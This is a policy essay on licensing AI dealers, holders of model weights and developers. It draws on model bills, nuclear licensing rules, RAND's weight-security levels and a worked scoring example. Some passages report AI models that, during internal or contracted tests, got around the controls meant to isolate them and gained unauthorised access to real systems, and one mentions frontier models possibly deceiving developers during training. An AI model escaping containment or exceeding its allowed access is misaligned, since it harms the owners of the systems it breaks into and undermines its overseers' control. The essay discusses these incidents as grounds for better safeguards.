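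Most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements never took effect. Of these examples, it would have come closest to a licence for holding AI equipment, because it set conditions on what the recipient could do after receiving it. It would have required a trusted buyer to sign a promise, but not to pass an examination.

### What a dealer's licence would add

A full dealer's licence would require a company to get approval before its first sale. The company would have to show who owns it, where it keeps its stock and how it records each transfer. A regulator could then refuse a shell company before it received any chips. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a regulator may first hear of an importer when one of its products causes trouble.

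Licensed dealers could also be required to sell only to licensed buyers. The seller in California would look up the Kuala Lumpur company's licence on an official list, confirm that it covered 2,000 chips, and report the sale. If the company had no licence, it would gain nothing by trying 19 other sellers. But a licence issued by mistake or obtained by fraud would work with every dealer, so sellers should still report orders that make no sense, even from licensed buyers.

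As a condition of the licence, inspectors could visit at any time and compare the dealer's stock with its books. As in chip audits, a dealer's purchases should equal its sales plus its remaining stock. The advantage here is that an inspector who also obtained the supplier's records could look for a gap without checking every customer.

Revocation would probably be the strongest of these powers. A dealer that expects to make $20 million from diverting chips may treat a $1 million fine as a business expense, but it can't treat the loss of its whole business that way. The threat works only if the regulator licenses the people as well as the company, since otherwise the same owners could apply again under a new name. A dealer that has lost its licence but still holds several thousand unsold chips is also a diversion risk, so the law should require it to sell them to another licensed dealer under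 supervision.

US gun dealers need a licence, and among AI products the closest comparison is chips, because a dealer cannot copy them. A licensing scheme could be limited to businesses that handle large numbers of data centre chips, but it would still favour big distributors, because a small reseller would have to spread the cost of applications and inspections over far fewer sales.

Licensing everyone who trades in systems that the EU classes as high-risk would be much harder to justify. It would cover resellers of hiring software, exam-marking tools and credit scoring programs. The danger in these products comes mainly from how they are built and used, and very little from who stocks them. For these products, the AI Act's combination of checks and fines seems about right, although a duty to keep customer lists would make recalls easier.

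### Downloads and cloud access

A dealer's licence works best for goods that somebody has to bring into the country. A customs officer can hold a server at the port, and the paperwork names whoever is importing it. If the hotel chain in Lyon buys the hiring program directly from the Toronto company's website, there is no shipment for customs to hold and no Dublin intermediary to license.

The AI Act partly answers this, because it applies to foreign providers that place systems on the EU market and to those whose systems' output is used in the EU. The Toronto provider would still need a representative in the EU even though it had no importer. The Act's definitions refer to supplying a system and don't require delivery of a physical copy, so they could plausibly cover a program that the hotel chain uses through a browser. It is less clear whether a European company that resells subscriptions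 to a foreign service is an importer, a distributor or just a sales agent. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to publish guidelines on supply-chain responsibilities during 2026, which would be a good place to settle this question.

If the hotel chain downloads a free foreign model and turns it into a tool for ranking applicants, the Act can treat the chain as the provider. This works because the Act regulates sensitive uses, so it can apply once someone puts the model to such a use. A control based on capability would have to take effect before the download, when the person downloading the model might be the only one involved who was inside the country.

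A government could require websites that host model weights to hold a dealer's licence and check each downloader's permit. This would be practical for large hosting companies with offices in the country. A foreign site could ignore the requirement, and if the government blocked it, people could reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. For openly published weights, a dealer's licence would therefore achieve little more than a register of downloaders.

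Cloud access is different because the model's weights stay on the provider's server. A customer in Lyon who uses a model on a server in Texas receives only its outputs, so there may be no importer or distributor to license. Know-your-customer rules fit this case better because the cloud company receives regular payments, can see unusual use and can close the account within minutes, whereas a dealer has no control over a chip after delivering it.

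These checks also have weaknesses. A VPN can give a customer in one country an internet address in another, so customers could easily have hidden their location from S. 5616's record of addresses. A customer can also pass the checks honestly and then resell access to people unknown to the cloud company. A rule for cloud companies would need to treat such resellers as distributors and make them check their own customers, because otherwise the record would identify only the reseller.

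A foreign customer who rents chips can also export a model without going through customs, by training it in an American data centre and downloading the weights at home. The Diffusion Rule listed this as a warning sign for cloud companies when the customer came from outside the trusted countries and the model was advanced enough to need an export licence. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to take the model abroad and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A customer could lie, and the company would then need technical limits on downloads to stop the weights from leaving.

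## Licences to possess powerful systems

A possession licence, unlike a dealer's licence, still binds the buyer after delivery. The most detailed attempt to draft one for AI is the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. The group's *Model Legislation* (2024) invites congressional offices to borrow part or all of the text. Congress has never voted on the bill.

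### Four permits for one model

The bill would create a federal agency and sort AI systems into four tiers of concern, according to a section-by-section commentary on the blog thezvi. The first threshold is 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, in the final training run. A system below that threshold starts in the lowest tier, and its developer has no duties.

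A common estimate of the computation C needed to train a language model is:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the second tier's threshold. Nine days after the bill came out in April 2024, Meta released Llama 3. Training its 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to put it in the second tier.

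A developer in the second tier must register its training plan in advance, including the location, the purpose and the maximum computation it will use. It must then test the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any benchmark the bill specifies, the developer must stop training and report it, because the system then belongs in the third, "high-concern" tier.

High-concern systems either have at least one capability that could pose major security risks or are at or very near the frontier of AI development. Under the second criterion, the world's most advanced general models would always be high-concern, even if all of them were harmless. The agency would have 12 months to define a fourth tier and 30 months to set its deployment requirements. Among other things, it would consider whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was safe. Nobody can supply one for a large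 language model, so the fourth tier would for now amount to a ban on deployment.

The permits begin at the high-concern tier. Suppose a company wants to train a model in that tier on 20,000 chips. Its hardware permit would cover only those chips, so adding 10,000 more would probably require a new application. Its training permit would cover one system with the features the company had declared. A model weights permit would let it keep the resulting file, and a deployment permit would let it offer the final version to a specified set of users. A panel is supposed to decide each application within 60 days, so four applications made one after another could take 240 days, although a company would probably file some of them together.

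The weights permit is a possession licence in the strict sense. It covers only one set of weights, and its holder is expected to prevent theft and keep them from anyone without a permit. A hospital that wanted its own copy would have to apply. The agency would score each application, partly on the applicant's reputation and liability insurance plans.

A developer that publishes its weights cannot keep them from people without permits. The bill requires the agency to weigh the benefits of open models and not to refuse them automatically, but thezvi argues that no open high-concern model could meet the criteria for deployment. That seems right, and the bill would have been clearer if it had explicitly banned publishing these models. Otherwise, a developer could spend a great deal on one before learning that it could not be published.

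Existing systems would be exempt, and specialised products such as weather forecasting programs and self-driving cars could use a form of less than two pages.

### Judges, appeals and prison terms

Three randomly chosen officials, whom the bill calls "AI Judges", would decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. They could approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. An unsuccessful applicant could appeal to a permanent board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

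Selecting judges at random makes it harder for a company to arrange a friendly panel, but the company can still improve its chances by reapplying. Suppose each judge independently has a 30% chance of approving a weak application, and approval takes two of three votes. The chance of approval is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. An applicant who could resubmit twice to new panels would have about a 52% chance of at least one approval. A later panel should therefore see the earlier refusal and ask what has changed.

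A person who trains a model after being refused a permit, knowingly breaks a permit's conditions or lies in an application could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit carries a term of six months to a year. As thezvi points out, this difference gives a developer who expects a refusal a reason not to apply.

The bill has a separate offence for chips. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, objected that anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one covered chip without the required form would commit a crime. A register does need a penalty for unreported transfers, because a smuggler would happily pay a small fee for late paperwork. But a criminal record is excessive for a technician who forgets a form when sending one chip for repair, and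 a civil fine would be enough for honest mistakes.

### The 2025 bill and private auditors

A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a rewritten bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It exempts narrow systems with limited applications and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training.

A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour. The 2024 bill would have started monthly testing at roughly that cost, whereas the 2025 bill starts at about 700 times as much.

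The new bill also shifts the examination to independent auditors, whom a developer would hire to certify that its safeguards were adequate to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office would review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The government would need fewer specialists of its own, which is an advantage when AI companies can pay them far more. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. The federal office could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and charging the developer.

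The second bill seems to regulate possession less than the 2024 design did. Its announced provisions include deployment permits and minimum security standards for data centres, but no permit for holding model weights. The $1 billion test is poorly suited to a company that buys a finished model, because that company would have spent nothing on training. The 2024 design addressed such buyers directly.

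### Counting chips, speed or computation

The three-stage memo, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, starts with the equipment instead. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences, but only the data centre licence resembles a possession licence.

| Proposal | What triggers the requirement | Who needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model bill | A high-concern system | The holder of the hardware, the trainer, the holder of the weights and the deployer |
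| 2025 model bill | A general-purpose system that costs at least $1 billion to train | The developer, before deployment |
| Three-stage memo | More than about 1,000 AI chips | The holder of the chips |
| | A training run above 10^27 bit operations | The trainer |
| | A model above a capability threshold | Whoever first releases it |
| ControlAI | Computing capacity above 10^17 FLOP per second | The data centre or cloud company |
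| | A training run above 10^25 FLOP | The developer |
| | An application built on a licensed model | The application's developer |

The two largest numbers are closer than they look. The memo's figure of 10^27 bit operations is probably the number of operations multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, as in US export rules. With 16-bit numbers, it would equal about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or six times ControlAI's threshold.

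ControlAI's threshold for data centres, 10^17 FLOP per second, is low. About 100 H100 chips reach it, and so does a single rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Even at full speed, a data centre of that size would need more than three years to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run. A low threshold makes it harder to hide a large run by dividing it among many small sites. But many universities and ordinary businesses with no prospect of training a leading model would also need licences.

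A regulator would have to revise either kind of hardware limit regularly as chips improve. The memo's limit would let people hold more computing power without a licence, because 1,000 newer chips can do more work. A limit on total speed would instead apply to smaller and cheaper groups of machines each year.

Training thresholds become outdated quickly too. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* cites data from Epoch AI showing that no publicly known model had exceeded 5 × 10^25 FLOP by April 2024. ControlAI's threshold would have covered only the largest runs at that time. Better algorithms now let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a threshold can cover harmless models while missing a dangerous one trained with less computation. Testing for capabilities avoids this problem but requires tests that people trust.

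The 2024 bill would make the agency check its high-concern thresholds by September 1 every year and fix any that were inadequate. thezvi also wants the agency to drop thresholds that are no longer necessary. Chilson calls the bill's rules on updating a "one-way ratchet" because they make requirements easier to tighten than to loosen. His objection is fair, because if thresholds can only become stricter, the agency will spend more and more of its time on models that have become ordinary.

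### What nuclear law forbids

US nuclear law shows how a possession offence can work. Under section 70.3 of *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material* (eCFR), nobody may "receive title to, own, acquire, deliver, receive, possess, use, or transfer" special nuclear material without a licence. This material includes plutonium, uranium-233, enriched uranium and any other material the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adds.

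Each verb covers conduct that the others would miss. Without a licence, a warehouse could store somebody else's plutonium if the law covered only ownership, and a bank could own plutonium in another company's vault if it covered only possession. Because the law covers both delivery and receipt, the seller and the buyer both break it if either lacks a licence. A violation does not require proof that the holder planned to hurt anyone. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

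A licensing law for AI might forbid anyone to acquire, receive, possess or transfer the weights of a covered model without a licence. Defining a covered model is difficult. A laboratory can identify plutonium by measurement even after someone melts it into a new shape, whereas an altered weights file no longer matches its hash. The law would have to cover altered copies that kept the dangerous capabilities, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular copy had kept them.

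People can also possess a file without knowing it. A storage company may hold an encrypted copy for a customer, or an employee's laptop may have backed one up automatically. The offence should therefore require knowledge, and somebody who discovers a copy should have a short period to report and delete it.

Nuclear rules also grade the danger by quantity. For the strictest security category, eCFR gives this formula:

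grams = (grams of U-235) + 2.5 × (grams of U-233 + grams of plutonium)

The category starts at 5,000 grams by this formula, so 2 kg of plutonium counts as much as 5 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. A hardware licence could add up chips in the same way, weighting each type by its speed. For example, 60 chips at 10^15 FLOP per second and 20 at 2.5 × 10^15 have a total of 1.1 × 10^17, just over ControlAI's limit. The nuclear rules also combine the stocks at neighbouring sites, and a chip law would need something similar to stop an operator from staying under the limit by dividing its machines between two buildings. Model weights don't add up like this, because ten copies of a model on a disk are no more capable than one, although they give a thief more opportunities to steal it.

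The 2024 model bill could also borrow a clause from eCFR's *Issuance of licenses*, which automatically allows a company licensed for an activity that produces special nuclear material to own and possess what it produces. The bill has separate permits for training and for weights. If the weights permit were late, a developer could finish an approved training run and be in unlawful possession of the result.

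### Controls on release in 2026

The Trump administration's steps towards licensing in 2026 concerned the release of models. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's letter of June 12, and restored them on July 1. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

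Anthropic kept the weights throughout. An export control of this kind could not have shown whether a cloud company held a second copy, or given the government a reason to inspect the building.

The June executive order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and companies can hardly design safeguards to meet a standard they have not seen. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports the delay in publication and argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complained in August that the administration was blocking releases on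 "unspecified criteria". ARI (2026) favours a framework set out in law.

Congress has started to consider more formal controls. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for compulsory Energy Department testing of models above a computation threshold. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two later proposals that go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

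None of this was law in early December 2026. Even if Congress passed both proposals, their main controls would apply to developers. MONITOR would require approval only when a developer wanted to release a model, so a developer could train one and keep it without approval. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act might notice that a company stored its weights carelessly, but because they would be examining the developer, they would be unlikely to find a copy that somebody had already sold to a broker.

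### Free speech and prior restraint

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 model bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint blocks communication before it takes place. American courts are extremely suspicious of such restraints, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

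The objection is strongest when a developer wants to publish weights. Researchers share models partly to exchange ideas, and a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code for much the same reason. But people don't read weights as they would read an argument or a story, and mostly use them to make a computer do something. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Under that reasoning, a licence requirement based on a model's ability to help make a biological weapon would have a decent chance of being upheld, while one based on the opinions in the model's answers would have almost none.

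A ban on possession restricts less communication than a ban on publication, since a hospital can hold a model without saying anything to anyone. But punishing people for having information is unusual. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make it a crime merely to possess obscene material at home. Legislators would need to show that the danger came from the working model and that less intrusive measures could not adequately control it. They could show this more easily for a few highly dangerous systems than for everything near the frontier.

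Procedure also affects whether a licensing scheme survives in court. When a Maryland board had to approve films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that the censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt decision by a court. The 2024 bill includes a 60-day target and a route to the courts, but it also provides for cases where the agency lacks the staff to meet the target. Another clause would stop judges from weakening a newly tightened rule without "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so was safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Both provisions would be easy to challenge. A firm deadline and an ordinary standard of review would make the scheme more likely to survive, but would also lead to some wrong approvals.

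### Favouritism and the cost of applying

Officials who can refuse permits can use that power to favour their friends. thezvi, which broadly supports the 2024 bill, worries that an agency able to consider an applicant's reputation might refuse Elon Musk a permit or shut out newcomers. Chilson goes further and calls the bill authoritarian, citing among other examples the agency head's power to close the whole frontier AI industry for six months on their own authority. Green-Lowe, the Center's director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that such an order would lapse after two months unless the president approved it. Two months is still a long time for one official to stop an industry, and a court should be able to review the order within days.

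The bill tries to keep the agency independent. The agency's senior staff could not own AI shares or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. ControlAI proposes a commission with staggered terms and nearly equal numbers from each party. These protections are useful, but published criteria would probably help more, because a rejected company could then show a judge where the agency had treated it differently from a rival.

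In 2026 the administration blocked releases without a licensing law, giving less warning and fewer rights of appeal than the 2024 bill would have given. This weakens one common argument against licensing, that a government without such a law will not interfere. Somebody who fears favouritism might reasonably prefer a narrow licensing law to ad hoc blocking, though perhaps not to a law that restrained both licensing and blocking.

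Licensing also favours companies that can afford to apply. A high threshold reduces this problem, since a company that spends $1 billion on training can pay for lawyers, and the 2024 bill would waive fees for research and open-source projects. But possession licences create a competition problem that developer licences do not. If a hospital needs a permit to run a model on its own machines but can use the same model over the internet without one, many hospitals will use the online version. The large cloud companies would gain customers, and more sensitive data would leave the hospitals. A simple licence for holders with good security would limit this effect, as would letting one licence cover several similar models.

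AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that legislators focus too much on safeguards inside the model, when others can also prevent harm. For example, a bank can block a suspicious payment, and a company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order. This is a good reason not to require licences for most open models. It is less convincing for a model that could help an attacker find ways around those defences, since the people running them would need time to adapt.

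### Holders in other countries

An American possession licence would mostly apply to people in the United States, so a strict law might slow down careful American companies while doing little about careless foreign ones.

A possession rule does have one advantage over a release rule. The US government cannot make a Chinese developer apply for permission before publishing dangerous weights, but it can forbid American cloud companies to host them and American businesses to keep them. An individual with a few good chips could still ignore the ban, but a large service with paying customers would be much easier to stop. The ban would be worth having only if the model's dangers depended on running it at scale, or on people with little technical skill having easy access to it.

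Export licences can protect weights that are still secret. According to JD Supra, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send closed weights anywhere in the world if their training had used at least 10^26 operations. Someone stealing the weights would have been unlikely to apply for one. International agreement would make licensing more effective, particularly if countries recognised each other's licences and refused transfers to unlicensed holders. Countries would first have to agree on which models to cover, and those hoping to catch up with the United States have a reason to refuse.

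### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the largest developers as organisations instead of licensing individual models. A company might come under the rules because of how much it spends on AI research and development, and the rules would then apply to how it handles risk across all its work.

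Basing the rules on a company's total spending would prevent it from avoiding them by dividing one training run into smaller pieces. The regulator could also look at security, staff and internal use of models long before a release, which matters if, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, frontier systems may deceive their developers even during training. A small company that fine-tuned an open model would not have to file anything.

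Recent American proposals mostly follow this approach. ARI's blueprint covers a handful of well-funded developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. If its other safeguards failed, the government could ask a court to block a system's development or use. The government would have to act first, whereas under a licence the developer waits for approval. Requiring a court order protects developers better against arbitrary refusals, but works less well if the danger appears within hours of a release.

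*The FRONTIER Act*, in its July 2026 text, also placed its duties on very large developers and would have licensed the outside assessors who check them. According to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the Act would create the first federal register of such developers and make them disclose their beneficial owners to the Commerce Department. Like New York's filings, these disclosures would show who owned a developer but not who hosted its weights.

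This lighter approach has political support. OpenAI backed licensing in 2023, but the state bills that have succeeded since then were more moderate, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. They mainly require developers to write and publish safety frameworks. The weakness is that a company can change its own framework. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that each of the three leading developers has gone back on or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. Outside standards would help, but many are unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the audits and severe-risk tests in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that do not yet exist. A licensing agency would also lack these methods, but would have to approve or refuse models in the meantime.

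For closed models, regulating the company is probably the better place to start, because a few developers hold the original weights and mostly decide who else receives them. But this approach does not cover later holders well. A cloud company may host a dangerous model without spending anything on AI research, and a bankrupt developer's creditors may acquire the weights without knowing how to protect them.

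A narrow possession licence could fill that gap. It would apply to anyone holding the unpublished weights of a model above a high danger threshold, and a developer could send a copy only to another licensed holder. The regulator might then supervise a few dozen organisations. If a developer went bankrupt, the court could sell the weights only to a licensed buyer or order their deletion. For a deletion, an inspector would need to watch the disks being wiped.

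## How an applicant would show it is capable

A regulator that licensed the holders of unpublished weights would have to tell careful holders from careless ones. A capable holder needs trained staff, protection against theft, control over who gets access, monitoring, a way of handling incidents, and the ability to shut the system down. An applicant could describe all of these in a document without having them, so the regulator also needs evidence that an inspector can test.

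| Ability | Evidence to ask for | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | The names, duties and experience of the people who run and guard the system | Interview them and give them a practice emergency |
| Protection against theft | A list of every machine that holds the weights, and an outside team's report on its attempts to steal them | Hire another team to try |
| Control over access | Every account that can read the weights, with a reason for each | Compare the list with the machines' own settings and the payroll |
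| Monitoring | Past alerts and what staff did about them | Stage suspicious downloads and see whether anyone notices |
| Incident response | A written plan and reports on past incidents | Hold an unannounced drill, and compare old reports with the logs |
| Shutdown | The procedure, and who may order it | Order a shutdown without warning and time it |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes measures that a large developer could cite in an application. In a company-wide effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. An inspector could check the accounts and traffic settings on the machines themselves. Reassigning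 engineers is evidence of effort, but it does not show how hard the weights are to steal.

A holder that serves customers can't block all outgoing traffic, but it can limit its speed. At 10 megabits per second, copying out a 200-gigabyte model would take about 44 hours, which would give the security team time to notice the theft. The connection could still carry text answers to several thousand people at once. An inspector can test the limit by trying to send out a large, harmless file.

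Monitoring is harder to test. Suppose inspectors stage n thefts and the holder's staff notice all of them. The formula for chip audits, turned round, gives the highest share of thefts p that the staff could normally miss and still have a 5% chance of this perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Even with a perfect score on 20 staged thefts, p is about 14%. Inspectors would need about 300 successes in a row to bring p down to 1%. Real thieves may also use methods that the inspectors have not thought of.

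An inspector can test a shutdown simply by ordering one and timing it. The best time is at night or on a holiday, when the person with authority to stop a profitable service may be hard to reach. Even a perfect result does not cover stolen copies, which the holder can no longer control.

Holders also have to stop the model itself from breaking out. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI now wants governments to require hosts and users, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control.

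### How the 2024 model bill would score applicants

Under the 2024 model bill, the agency would use this kind of evidence to score each permit application. According to thezvi, the general factors include the applicant's plan for detecting and reporting incidents and its demonstrated ability to forecast its models' capabilities. The agency would also score the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans.

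The agency would apply separate criteria to hardware and weights. For hardware, it would look at how the applicant checks and controls its customers, secures its computers and guards against physical theft. For weights, it would ask whether the applicant knows its customers' real identities, prevents theft and limits access to people with permits. It would also consider how dangerous the weights are.

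Separate criteria make sense because a thief has to carry away a rack of servers but can copy a file over a network. The danger of the weights is the same for every applicant, so it would be more useful for setting the pass mark than as part of an applicant's score. Forecasting ability matters for a company that trains models, but a hospital that wants to run a finished model has no forecasts to show.

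The bill also lists the plan to monitor a model and shut it down under the deployment criteria, so a company that kept a model for its own research might get a weights permit without showing that it could shut the model down. That looks like a mistake after the OpenAI incident.

The agency could require outside audits, limits on computation and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in with the holder's permission. But the bill leaves most of the standards to the agency. As thezvi points out, a company could spend a lot of money on its application without knowing what would get it approved.

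### What nuclear applicants have to show

Under section 70.23 of the US nuclear rules, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves an application if it can make a list of findings, without scoring the applicant. The applicant must be qualified by training and experience to use the material for the purpose it has requested. Its equipment, facilities and procedures must be adequate to protect health and minimise danger to life or property.

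"Adequate" leaves plenty of room for judgement. But the Commission has to make every finding that applies, so excellent staff cannot make up for poor security, as they could under a points system. Reputation is not a separate finding, although a bad safety record would make it harder for an applicant to claim relevant experience.

The safeguards also have to keep working after the applicant gets its licence. The rules on eCFR define "management measures" as work, generally ongoing, that keeps a holder's safeguards reliable, including maintenance, training, audits and incident investigations. An AI licence would need something similar. Because a cloud company may change its software every week, a penetration test from January would be poor evidence of its security in June.

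Under the nuclear rules, the Commission may also take action against suppliers and contractors individually. AI holders depend on contractors too. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were in a testing environment run by another company, which had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic says that its security work that year had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. An applicant's list of machines should therefore include its contractors' machines.

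Nuclear inspectors have a large advantage because they can measure radiation and weigh plutonium using standards agreed over decades. The closest equivalent to those standards for model weights is a scale RAND published in 2024.

### Security levels for model weights

RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels (SL) by the kind of attacker that a holder could probably stop:

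| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
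| SL5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A standard that describes the attacker is more useful than a list of locks and passwords, because a holder cannot pass it just by buying the right products. But a regulator can't hire 1,000 people for several years to test an applicant for SL5, so at the higher levels it would have to judge the defences partly from their design.

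It is hard to find out which level the leading developers meet. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first use of the company's ASL-3 standard, which aims partly to prevent the theft of model weights. In the same month, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard covered. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company could apparently meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

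According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires protection against insiders and mentions SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. Recommending SL4 is not evidence that Anthropic meets it. Blockchain News reported that Anthropic also cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible".

OpenAI's own models could break into its research network, which is difficult to reconcile with SL4, although the incident does not prove that a thief could have copied the company's weights. Leading developers can probably stop most criminals, but none appears to have shown publicly that it meets SL4.

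A licence that required SL5 would therefore be a ban, even for the company that trained the model. A regulator could instead demand SL3 from every holder now and set a deadline for SL4 for the most dangerous models. The regulator should also control the wording of the standard, since a company that writes its own standard can narrow it in a footnote.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give this job to US government agencies. Within six months, they would publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. Six months seems enough for rules on guarding weights, since RAND has done much of that work, but it is very little time to agree on how to measure the chance that people will lose control of a model.

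### An "AI driver's licence"

A proposed "AI driver's licence" would test individual users instead of organisations. Anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system would take a course on using it safely and ethically, then pass an exam, which together would take roughly five to twelve hours. An international body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and companies that offered advanced systems would have to check that each customer had one. There would be no background checks, to keep the scheme quick and cheap.

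An ethics course and exam could help with carelessness. A nurse who had taken the course might hesitate before pasting patient records into a chatbot, and a manager might learn not to trust a program's ranking of job applicants. The course would do little about deliberate misuse, because someone planning to make a poison can also pass the exam.

Testing individual users also would not protect the weights, because it would not check how the organisation stores them. Every doctor in a hospital could have a licence while the hospital kept a dangerous model on an unprotected disk.

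The proposal would use the EU AI Act's definition of high-risk systems, which is a poor match for the danger. A recruiter would need a licence to use a hiring program, but somebody asking a general chatbot about dangerous germs might not. If 10 million people each spent eight hours on the course and exam, licensing would also take 80 million hours, or about 40,000 years of full-time work. Employers could get most of the benefit by training the staff who use AI for sensitive decisions.

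### A university and a cloud company

Suppose a developer has an unpublished model that is unusually good at biology, and two organisations apply to hold a copy of the weights. A university wants to study how the model works. It would keep the weights on one server in a locked room, with no internet connection, and let five researchers use them. It has two security officers, and neither is on duty after six in the evening. A cloud company wants to offer the model to approved customers from 12 data centres. It has a security team on duty day and night and a recent certificate from an outside auditor, but 300 employees could access the weights. Two years ago, the company took three months to report a break-in.

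Under a fixed checklist, each applicant might need trained staff, a written incident plan, an access list, a tested shutdown procedure, an outside security certificate and a security team on duty at all hours. The cloud company has all six. The university lacks the certificate and a night security team, so the regulator would refuse its application, even though nobody can attack its server over the internet at night.

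Now suppose a panel marks both applicants out of 10 on each ability and on reputation. It multiplies each mark by a weight and adds up the results, for a maximum of 100. The pass mark is 70. All the figures are invented:

| | University | Cloud company | Panel A's weight | Panel B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | 7 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Protection against theft | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Control over access | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
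| Monitoring | 4 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Incident response | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Shutdown | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Reputation | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Panel A's total** | **77** | **66** | | |
| **Panel B's total** | **67** | **72** | | |

Panel A approves the university and refuses the cloud company, the opposite of the checklist result. Panel B gives the same marks but puts slightly more weight on monitoring and incident response, which reverses both decisions. Neither set of weights is unreasonable. If the agency had not published its weights, the applicants could not have predicted the result.

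It is probably better to approve both with different conditions. The nuclear rule's phrase about the purpose requested helps here. The university could have a licence for one offline server, which it would have to switch off and lock away outside working hours. The cloud company could start with two data centres and 20 authorised employees, then add more after passing a theft test.

### Fixed rules and judgement

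With a checklist, the university could at least plan. It would know before applying that it needed a certificate and a night team, and could work out whether the research was worth the cost. If the regulator refused an applicant that had everything on the list, a court could easily see the mistake.

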